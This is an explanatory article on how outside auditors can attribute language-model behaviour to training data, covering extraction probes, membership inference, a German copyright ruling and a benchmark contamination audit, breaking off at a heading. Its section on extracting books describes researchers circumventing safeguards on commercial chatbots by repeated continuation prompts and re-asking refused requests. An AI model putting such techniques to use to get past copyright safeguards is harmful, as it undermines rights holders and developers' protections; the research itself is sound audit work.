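# Attributing model behaviour to training data without access to the original corpus

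## What does it mean to trace a behaviour to training data, and what can an outside auditor see?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns its behaviour during training, when developers tune its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous collection of text. When the model gives a strange answer, that collection is an obvious place to look for the reason. Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's particular output.

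Most research on attribution assumes access to the training data, which an outside auditor usually lacks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored large developers on what they disclose and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. An auditor without the data can query the model, and sometimes download it, but has to infer from the model what the training data contained.

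### How developers train a language model

Training runs in stages, each with its own kind of data. The clearest public view of these stages comes from the few developers who release everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, down to the individual data sources.

In pre-training, the developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict each next token, and after every batch adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more likely. The gradient is the list of those directions, one per weight. Olmo 3's pre-training mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages make up 76% of it, academic PDFs about 14%, computer code about 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. The team started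 with 252.6 billion crawled web documents, discarded most of them as spam, fragments or non-English text, and cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion by removing copies. It then used the pages it rated highest up to seven times. An outsider who counts copies of a text on the web therefore learns little about how often that text appeared in training.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selectively chosen mix of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically with less data than pre-training and more than post-training. Olmo 3's mid-training mix is 100 billion tokens, a little over a quarter of them web text. Much of the rest is machine-written maths problems, code, questions with answers, worked chains of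 reasoning and, at about 6%, instructions paired with responses. A short further phase of training on long documents produces the base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Post-training turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts with example answers to imitate. Olmo 3 adds preference tuning, where the data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The data are prompts and a scoring rule, so a behaviour learned this way may have no source document. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training took about nine of the 56 days of training.

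### One wrong dose, five claims

Take a hypothetical case. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot, and the chatbot keeps recommending a daily dose of a painkiller that the medicines regulator withdrew some years ago. Old patient leaflets with that dose are still on the web. An auditor who concludes that the chatbot "got it from the training data" could mean any of these:

- Membership: an old leaflet was in the training data.
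- Memorisation: the weights store the leaflet's wording, so that someone could recover information about it from the model.
- Influence: without the leaflet in training, the chatbot would answer differently.
- Stage: the old dose entered at a certain stage, say pre-training, and not at another.
- Composition: the data were of a certain kind, for instance heavy with medical leaflets that predate the withdrawal.

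Proving that a text was in the training data does not show that the model memorised it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted passages in the pre-training data of otherwise ordinary models, randomly assigning each passage between 0 and 256 copies. Memorisation depended on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus: the models memorised a password that appeared once in a smaller corpus better than the same password in a larger one. *Hubble* also trained six models with the passages inserted at different phases of pre-training, and found that models can forget text that stops appearing. The leaflet could therefore have been in the data early on and left nothing that anyone can now recover.

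Showing that a model has memorised a document also does not show that the document influenced its other outputs. The best evidence is fairly old and comes from small models, but the experiment is unusually direct. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of the same two million or so documents. They could then compare models that had trained on a given document with models that had not. A document's memorisation score is how much training on it improved accuracy on the document itself, and its influence on another text is how much it improved accuracy on that text. Documents with low memorisation scores had little influence on anything, but the most heavily memorised documents were not the most influential. Above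 a memorisation score of 0.4, the largest influence a document had on any held-out article dropped markedly. The researchers suspect that many of these documents are low-quality text that a model can learn only by rote and that helps with nothing else, but the held-out set may simply have contained nothing relevant. Either way, a chatbot might recite the old leaflet on request while its dosing advice comes from forum posts, or from a few hundred careless answers in the fine-tuning data.

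Showing that a document influenced an answer also doesn't establish at which stage of training it did so. Olmo 3's mid-training mix reuses a filtered slice of the web crawl and contains 1.1 billion tokens from an existing supervised fine-tuning dataset. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included such material to prepare the model for post-training. A leaflet, or a question and answer based on it, could therefore appear at two or three points in a model's training, and knowing that the answer depends on it doesn't establish which appearance mattered. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning experiments in which spurious rewards worked as well as true ones, a result they link to mid-training data that contained the evaluation. Gains that seemed to come from reinforcement learning may therefore have come from mid-training.

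A claim about the composition of training data describes the texts as a whole, so no single document can establish it. An auditor may be able to support such a claim without identifying any particular document.

Some inferences in the other direction are safe. If removing the leaflet from the training data would change the answer, the leaflet must have been in the data. Memorisation of the leaflet also implies membership by definition, although when an auditor recovers the wording, the model may have learned it from a web page that quoted the leaflet.

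Which claim matters depends on who is asking. Authors and publishers mostly want to establish membership, and increasingly memorisation, since Wei and colleagues expect that courts could draw finer distinctions based on how much of a work a model has memorised. Benchmark makers, who publish test questions to compare models, want to know whether the questions were in the training data (membership) and whether that raised the score (influence). Regulators are concerned with both memorisation and composition. European privacy law gives people a right to have personal data erased, so it matters whether a model can reveal such data (memorisation), while the EU's AI Act requires developers to provide summaries of their training data (composition). A safety auditor with the drug-dose case mainly needs to establish influence and stage, because the repair depends on the stage. A developer can replace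 bad fine-tuning examples in days, but fixing a fault in the pre-training data may mean filtering billions of documents and starting training again.

### Attribution as a counterfactual question

To ask whether the leaflet caused the answer is to ask about a model that nobody trained: same developer, same recipe, same data except for the leaflet. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues write the influence of a training text x on another text x′ as

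influence(x ⇒ x′) = average of M(x′) over models trained with x − average of M(x′) over models trained without x

where M is any measure of what the model does with x′. They used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. For the chatbot, M could be the probability that it states the withdrawn dose when a user asks. The averages matter because chance differences between two training runs swamp the effect of one document. Setting x′ equal to x gives the memorisation score, so in this scheme memorisation is a text's influence on itself.

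Their news data contain a case similar to the leaflet. A held-out article reported a recall of turkey meat over salmonella, and one training article from a different outlet covered the same recall. Training on that article raised accuracy on the held-out one by 3.6 percentage points. When the training set held a near-identical copy of the held-out article, the gain could reach 37.8 points. Strong influence in these small models usually came with heavy overlap in wording, but Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues suspected that in more capable models, texts that share only meaning would also show strong influence. If so, an auditor who searches for the leaflet's exact phrases could miss the text that influenced the model's output.

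The formula can also mislead an auditor when information is repeated. Suppose 300 websites carry the old leaflet. If one is removed, the model can still learn the dose from the other 299, so each copy scores close to zero, even if the 300 together are the whole cause. The experiment showed this effect among documents with near-duplicates, whose memorisation scores fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). For the chatbot, the sensible counterfactual is to remove every text that states the old dose, which requires finding them all.

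Almost no one can afford to run this comparison on a modern model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million at rental prices. Four hundred such runs, even on a quarter of the data each, would cost about $275 million. Practical methods therefore estimate the answer without retraining, usually from gradients. Roughly, gradient methods check whether a training step on the leaflet would move the weights in a direction that also makes the bad answer more likely.

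These estimates also become less accurate when many documents teach the same fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a prediction that a model trained without certain examples will no longer show the behaviour. Retraining large models to test this was impractical, so the team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, knowing exactly which documents taught each one. With one document per fact, a widely used estimator called TRAK ranked the right document first about nine times in ten. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it recovered fewer than a tenth of those documents, and a second estimator, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. The team's changes to the scoring recover much of the lost accuracy, but the default methods do worst when many documents repeat the same content, as with a widely copied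 leaflet.

All of this assumes that the attributor has the training data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) define an attribution method as a function that takes a test question, a trained model and the training set, and returns a score for each training example. Without the training set, the function lacks an input and there are no examples to score. They consider five situations in which the attributor lacks the trained model or the means to train one, and assume full access to the data in all five. They argue that missing data breaks the task more severely than a missing model does, and they leave the problem of missing data to membership inference, the family of tests for whether a given text was in the training data.

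An auditor without the corpus has to supply the candidate training texts. Rights holders have an advantage because they already have the text they want to ask about. The auditor of the chatbot starts with a behaviour and must guess which texts might have caused it, or find a substitute for the corpus to search.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, but nothing else. Grey-box access adds some internal signal, such as the probability the model assigned to each token. White-box access covers the weights, gradients, activations (the intermediate values the network computes on its way to an output) and the ability to fine-tune. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and deployed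 the system, such as data, code, logs, documentation and internal test results. The table follows the paper's account of which techniques each kind of access permits and adds what that access would mean for the wrong dose.

| Access | Techniques it allows | In the drug-dose case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Test sets; attacks by hand, by automated search or borrowed from another model | Ask about the dose in many ways; try to draw out the leaflet's wording |
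| Grey-box | The above, plus attacks guided by token probabilities | Measure how probable the leaflet's exact wording is under the model |
| White-box | The above, plus gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internals, fine-tuning | Compute gradients for candidate leaflets; compare the weights with those of the base model, if the developer released it |
| Outside-the-box | Review of data, methods and source code; no queries | Search the corpus for the old dose |

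Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds, so a developer could share the whole corpus without the model, or the reverse. Gradient-based scoring of every training example requires white-box access for the gradients and outside-the-box access for the data, and few outsiders ever have both.

Papers use these terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps Casper and colleagues' three levels of model access and treats information about the model, including its training data, as a separate dimension. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, counts the training data as part of white-box access and uses "grey-box" for access to the records of a company that deploys someone else's model. Under that definition, an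 auditor who can download a model but can't see its training data does not have white-box access. Readers of an audit that claims white-box access should therefore check which definition the auditor used.

When a developer offers a model only through an API, outsiders have black-box access, or grey-box access if the API also returns token probabilities. Some developers also accept fine-tuning jobs through the API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, which lets an auditor use one white-box technique without having the weights. Invited evaluators often get little more than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate"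 access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

An auditor who can only query the model also cannot tell whether training caused the behaviour. The pharmacy's chatbot may be retrieving an old leaflet from the pharmacy's document store each time it answers, or following a line in the pharmacy's instructions. In either case, searching for a training example would waste effort. The pharmacy could check its own records quickly, but an outside regulator, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* gives as the typical black-box investigator, would need the pharmacy's cooperation.

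Fully open models, such as Olmo 3, are at the other extreme, where an outsider can get everything listed in the table. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another, whose release includes saved weights from each major stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, along with the data mixtures and training code. Few auditors will be asked to examine these models, but researchers can use them to check an attribution method against the true answer.

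Open-weight models with closed data lie in between, and they are common. Anyone can download the weights and run everything in the white-box row, though sometimes only on the final model. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no released base version. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 criteria on average. Of these, 23 stated how much data the developer had used, but only one met the criterion on naming public datasets, and none gave a sufficient breakdown by subject or enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the data. The criteria are strict and give no credit for partial disclosure, so the scores understate what a reader could learn from the documentation. Newer releases are not reliably better. Meta's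 first Llama report named its data sources and the proportion of each, but Islam and Zaman found no equivalent breakdown in the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If the pharmacy had built its chatbot on a model like these, the auditor could compute a gradient for any old leaflet on the web but would have no list of training data to check for that leaflet.

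## Can a model's output prove that a text was in its training data?

An auditor who has a candidate text, such as the old leaflet with the withdrawn dose, can first check whether the model will recite it. If the model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, it probably trained on it, because a paragraph can continue in so many ways that a model would almost never produce the same wording by chance. The inference is stronger when the match is longer, and weaker when the text is predictable or the model could have got the words from another source.

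### The standard probe

Researchers usually take 100 tokens of a known text, give the model the first 50 (about 38 English words) and check whether it outputs the next 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models.

The test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the model outputs its most probable token at every step, so each text gets a single yes or no. Chatbots usually pick each token at random, weighted by its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues therefore defined a probabilistic version in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the model, given the first part, has a probability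 of at least p of producing the exact remainder at least once in n independent attempts.

Let q be the chance that one attempt gives the exact remainder. It equals the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the tokens before it. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To see at least one success with probability p, an auditor therefore needs, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out,

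n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

The table works this out for a 50-token remainder, on the simplifying assumption that every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of the exact 50 tokens in one sample | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 210,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | about 580 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 38 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 4 |

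Greedy decoding would succeed at the first attempt in all four rows, since the correct token is always the most probable one. It fails if even one correct token is less probable than an alternative. Suppose 49 of the tokens each have probability 0.99, and the other has 0.45 while a wrong token has 0.55. Greedy decoding then always picks the wrong token at that point, but about 27% of random samples contain the whole passage. Hayes and colleagues warn that figures based on greedy decoding, including those in company reports, can understate how much training text users would see.

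An auditor with grey-box access can skip the sampling and multiply the token probabilities to get q, the probability that the model generates the passage. With black-box access, a few hundred queries per passage is practical, but a couple of hundred thousand usually isn't, so the auditor can't detect weakly memorised text.

Memorisation depends heavily on the book and the model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models for memorisation of 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, either whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, which the team could extract almost verbatim from its first few words.

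### What else can produce a match

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes completion from extraction. A model completes a text if it produces the second part when given the first. This counts as extraction only if someone also establishes that the text was in the training data. An outside auditor observes only completions and has to argue separately that the text was in the training data.

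A model can complete some texts without having memorised them because anyone could predict what comes next, as in a list that counts upward in Roman numerals or a piece of boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated part of Liu and colleagues' work on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, found that software licences were especially common among the texts the model could complete. Patient leaflets also contain boilerplate, such as the sentence about keeping medicines away from children. A chatbot's correct completion of that sentence is no evidence that the leaflet was in its training data, so the auditor should test the parts that nobody could guess.

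Liu and colleagues measured how often models can still complete a text after it is removed from their training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and kept the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for about 152,000 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When the team instead deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence, the retrained models completed about 1%.

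Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random sample of the surviving sequences and found slightly different copies of every one. The retrained model had therefore seen nearly the same text, which the deletion had missed, so the 40% is not a false-positive rate in the ordinary sense. As the filter became stricter, the surviving sequences were increasingly simple patterns. The team found no case in which a model had composed a matching passage creatively, at least at these sizes.

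A second experiment by the same team shows how much a model's output can differ from its training text. The team took a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, too recent for the models to have seen, and made many corrupted versions by replacing about half of its tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original post verbatim. The fine-tuning data contained no long run of words from the post, so an exact-match search would have found nothing, and in such a case the model's output is better evidence of exposure than the corpus itself.

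Completion is much weaker evidence about where the developer got the text. A model can learn a novel's famous paragraphs from reviews, fan sites and study guides without training on the novel itself. It can also learn them from another model's output. Developers now train on large amounts of machine-written text, as the Olmo 3 documentation shows, and if that text reproduces passages from a book, the new model may memorise them. In both cases the words were in the training data, but the developer may never have held a copy of the original work. This difference could decide a dispute over whether a company downloaded a pirated library. It matters less to the auditor of the pharmacy chatbot, who mainly wants to know whether the old dosing text reached the model.

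A match also proves nothing about training if the chatbot is quoting a leaflet from the web or the pharmacy's document store.

### Whole books from commercial models

The standard probe works poorly on commercial chatbots because they answer requests rather than simply continue a text, and because they have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted material. Ahmed and colleagues adapted the probe and tried it on the commercial models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025.

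The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, typically part of its first sentence or two, and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If the reply reproduced at least 60% of the expected words in one unbroken run, they kept asking the model to continue, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to circumvent safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

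To score the result, a program aligns the model's output with the book and finds runs of identical words. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards anything still shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in the surviving passages divided by the length of the book. The rules are deliberately strict, so they exclude a perfect 90-word quotation and may exclude text in the wrong order.

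The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* show how wide the spread was.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Safeguards circumvented first | Cost of the continuation run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes | $1.37 |

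Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of the book or less, even though the team had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. The scores can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the team tuned the settings separately for each model.

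None of the four companies has published its corpus, so Ahmed and colleagues rely on the length of the recovered passages as evidence that they were in the training data. Earlier work accepted exact matches of 50 tokens as strong evidence, while Ahmed and colleagues require at least 100 words. They claim only that the recovered passages were in the training data, except for the four books that Claude reproduced almost completely, where they claim the whole book was.

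The experiment had one negative control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after every model's training cut-off. As expected, none of the models continued its opening successfully. But one book is a small control, and because the attempt ended at the first step, the scoring rules were never tested on output for an unseen book. GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* is somewhat reassuring. The model wrote scenes with the book's characters and events in different words and scored exactly zero, so the measure does not count paraphrase. It is hard to see how a model could produce thousands of words of a novel in order without having trained on them. The experiment's evidence that a text was in the training data is about as good as output alone can provide.

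By the end of November 2025, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. When the team's 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### How a court reasoned from lyrics to memorisation

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court relied on similar evidence in a case that GEMA, a German society that manages music copyrights, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost identically in response to requests as simple as asking for the lyrics of a named song.

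Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training, so the court did not have to infer membership. It had to decide whether the model still contained them. According to Intellepedia's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns and no specific texts, and that the output depends on the user's prompt and on random sampling. The court compared the originals with the outputs and concluded that texts this long and complex could not have matched by coincidence. Since the prompts contained little more than a title, the words had to come from the model. The court also cited computer-science research showing that training data can be retrieved from a model's weights.

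OpenAI argued that GEMA should have to identify the specific data inside the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court rejected this argument, holding it was enough that the model could generate recognisable lyrics from what it had learned in training. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage stating that token probabilities in the memorised content were "often close to 100%". If each token has a 99% probability, the model reproduces a 50-token passage in most samples, so sampling randomness does little to weaken the inference that the text was in the training data.

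The court's reasoning is sound, but an outside auditor usually has more to prove. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data, so the court only had to rule out coincidence. If a developer denies having trained on a text, the auditor also has to use the output to show that the text was in the training data, and the model may have learned it from a second-hand copy. Song lyrics appear on many websites, so the outputs alone could not have shown where OpenAI obtained them.

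Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in two American cases, against Anthropic and Meta, both remarked on the lack of compelling evidence that the companies' models could output copies of the plaintiffs' works.

The Munich ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case goes next to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Deutschlandfunk's radio report *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (28 April 2026) gives OpenAI's objection that the judgment rests on a misunderstanding of how models work, because they store no copies of training data that someone could simply retrieve. The Munich Regional Court has since repeated its reasoning in a case against Suno, whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an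 MP3 file, which also stores a work in altered and incomplete form, and that the ruling contradicts an English court's view of an image model.

### The SWE-bench audit

Benchmark makers also look for evidence in a model's output that their test questions were in its training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real bug report from a public software project. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) concluded that every frontier model it tested had been trained on at least some of the tasks and solutions.

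OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a specific parameter name that the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that name and roughly the right version of the software in which the parameter had appeared.

For the audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, tests and original human fix (the "gold patch"). It then had 15 turns to get the target model to reveal details, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained and labelled the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". Where the label was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions. OpenAI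 staff then manually reviewed the strong examples that appear in the post.

An obvious weakness of the design is that the prober held the answers and could use hints over 15 turns to steer a model towards the right fix. The audit depends on the second judge to catch this, but OpenAI doesn't report how accurate that judge was. It also reports no control tasks that the target models could not have seen. Without them, we can't estimate the false-positive rate, which is how often the judges would find strong contamination when a capable model was questioned this way about an unfamiliar task. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks were labelled as strong contamination.

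The three published examples vary in quality. In one, GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a task description, which said that a login function in Django, a web framework, should not query the database when the user name is missing. OpenAI says that the model output the exact gold patch, but the two versions printed in the post differ. In the real patch, the function looks for the user name under an alternative label and then checks whether the name or password is missing. GPT-5.2 put the check before the lookup, so its version would apparently reject users on sites that pass the name under another label, such as an e-mail address. The fragment also described most of the fix, so only the check for a missing password, which it didn't mention, suggests memorization.

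In the second example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, and the lines beneath it. A model could hardly guess a comment's exact wording, so the quotation is good evidence that Claude trained on Astropy's code. It is weak evidence that Claude trained on the patch, because the patch deletes those lines, which were already in Astropy's public code.

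The Gemini example is the most convincing. Given only the task's identifier, the model described the bug and reproduced the corrected line of code with its exact position in the file. It could not have inferred these from the question. But the identifier consists of the project's name and a number from its public development history, so Gemini may have learned the fix from that history and never seen the benchmark. Which source it learned from makes no difference to the fairness of the score.

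OpenAI's conclusion is probably right, because the projects are public, many developers train on them, and the Gemini example is hard to explain otherwise. The audit cannot show how widespread the contamination is or how many points it added to any model's score.

OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, which serves as a rough substitute for a control. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch, so the judges evidently do not find strong contamination on every benchmark. On that basis OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, for example because the tests require details that the description omits. The withdrawal doesn't undermine the earlier comparison, because OpenAI's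 stated reasons concern faulty tasks and not contamination.

### Asking for the surprising words

A model may have memorised much of a text and still fail to reproduce 50 tokens of it, or a filter may block the output. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) ask the model for one word at a time. The method needs only black-box access.

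The auditor first runs the text through a small reference model, which estimates how predictable each word is. Ravichander and colleagues used BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, because small models memorise much less. They selected words that BERT found improbable, or for which it ranked many alternatives higher. In one of their examples, a character tells someone that they are so far from her inner circle that they are "basically a hexagon". The auditor can also drop any selected words that a few small chatbots guess correctly. The auditor then blanks out one remaining word at a time, asks the model under audit to fill the gap, and counts the correct answers. In the test on books, two correct words were enough to flag a passage as memorised.

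About half of the passages in that test came from well-known books, and the rest came from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. For GPT-4, with characters' names as the surprising words, the method flagged 75% of the well-known passages, and 82% of all the passages it flagged were from well-known books. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 16%. An alternative method, which asked the model to continue the passage and counted the words its continuation shared with the original, did far worse, with an implied false-positive rate of about 48%.

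A false-positive rate of 16% is too high to prove that any single passage was in the training data. Half the passages in this test were genuine, but the share would be lower in many audits, and more of the flagged texts would then be false alarms. If only one candidate text in ten had been in the training data, about two-thirds of the flagged texts would be false alarms. The comparison also favours the method because famous old books differ from new ones in more than whether they were in the training data. People quote and summarise them widely, so GPT-4 may know the characters second-hand. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that age and frequency may differ between the two groups.

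A harder test used 100 New York Times articles that the newspaper submitted as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI, and 100 CNN articles published after the models' training data ended. When it chose words by rank, the method flagged 44 of the Times articles and 24 of the CNN articles. Filtering out words that small chatbots could guess reduced the counts to 14 and 6, respectively.

The researchers also deliberately fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions that it was unlikely to have seen. The model guessed 17% of the improbable words correctly before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. With the filter, the figures were 7% and 85%. The gap is large, but fine-tuning on a few hundred questions leaves a much stronger trace than seeing them once among billions of documents. The 17% also shows how often a capable model can fill in a supposedly surprising word from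 context and general knowledge. This makes one of the paper's signs of contamination in another benchmark unpersuasive, because GPT-4 could have inferred the word it supplied, "photosynthesis", from a school science question about what the process produces.

For the leaflet, the auditor could blank out the printer's reference number or an unusual phrase in the storage instructions. The old dose would be a poor choice, because a model could have learned it from any of the hundreds of pages that state it.

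### Why silence proves nothing

All of these methods can produce evidence that a text was in the training data, but none can show that it wasn't. One reason is that models memorise only a small part of what they train on. Ravichander and colleagues report that earlier work recovered about 1% of training data by prompting with the first part of each text. If that rate applies to the leaflet, and the auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that the leaflet was or was not in the data, a failed probe should lower the estimate that it was from 50% to about 49.7%.

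A model may also have memorised a text and not output it. In Ahmed and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. The team recovered more of the text when it restarted from the opening of each chapter and repeated refused requests. Later tests may also fail to reproduce text that a model once output. The Times lawsuit relies on near-exact copies of the newspaper's articles that GPT-4 had produced, but by May 2024 Ravichander and colleagues could no longer get exact reproductions. This was probably because OpenAI had added further training or output filters, neither of which would necessarily remove the text from the weights.

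In the book study, only two books failed at the first step on all four models: the control novel and *The Duchess War*, a romance from 2012. *The Duchess War* is in Books3, a collection of pirated books that has circulated since 2020 and is included in several common pre-training datasets, so some of the models may well have trained on it. The control novel was almost certainly in none of their training data, but the models' output does not distinguish the two books.

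## Can a statistical test show that a text was used when the model does not recite it?

Training on a text makes the model assign that text a higher probability. This increase can be detectable in the model's token probabilities even when it is much too small for the model to recite anything. Membership inference tests are designed to detect it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version for classifiers, models that sort records into categories. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the auditor measures the probability the model assigns to the old leaflet's wording.

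Some texts are easy for every model to predict, so a good score for the leaflet is little evidence that the model was trained on it until the auditor has something to compare the score with. Most of the difficulties below come from that comparison.

### Three scores

The simplest score is the loss, the model's average surprise per token:

loss(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

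where T is the number of tokens in the text x. The auditor flags x if its loss falls below a chosen threshold. Patient leaflets share so much standard wording that their loss is low whether or not a model trained on them.

The Min-K% score takes the same average over only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, often 20%. At 20%, the score for a 500-token leaflet uses 100 tokens, probably product names, doses and reference numbers, and leaves out the boilerplate. The reasoning is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer.

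The third score subtracts the loss under a second model, called the reference:

score(x) = loss(x; audited model) − loss(x; reference model)

A strongly negative score means the audited model predicts the leaflet better than a comparable model does. The comparison corrects for boilerplate, provided the reference model was not trained on the leaflet too. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that most of the reference models they tried worked poorly. They point out that a suitable reference is hard to find because developers all collect much the same web pages.

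All three scores use token probabilities and so need grey-box access, and the third also needs the reference model.

Researchers measure the success of these tests in two ways. AUC is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to have been used than a randomly chosen unseen text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detection rate is the share of training texts that the test flags at a fixed false-positive rate, usually 1%. The detection rate is more relevant to accusing a developer of using a particular text, and it can be tiny even when the AUC is fairly high.

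### Why the early successes misled

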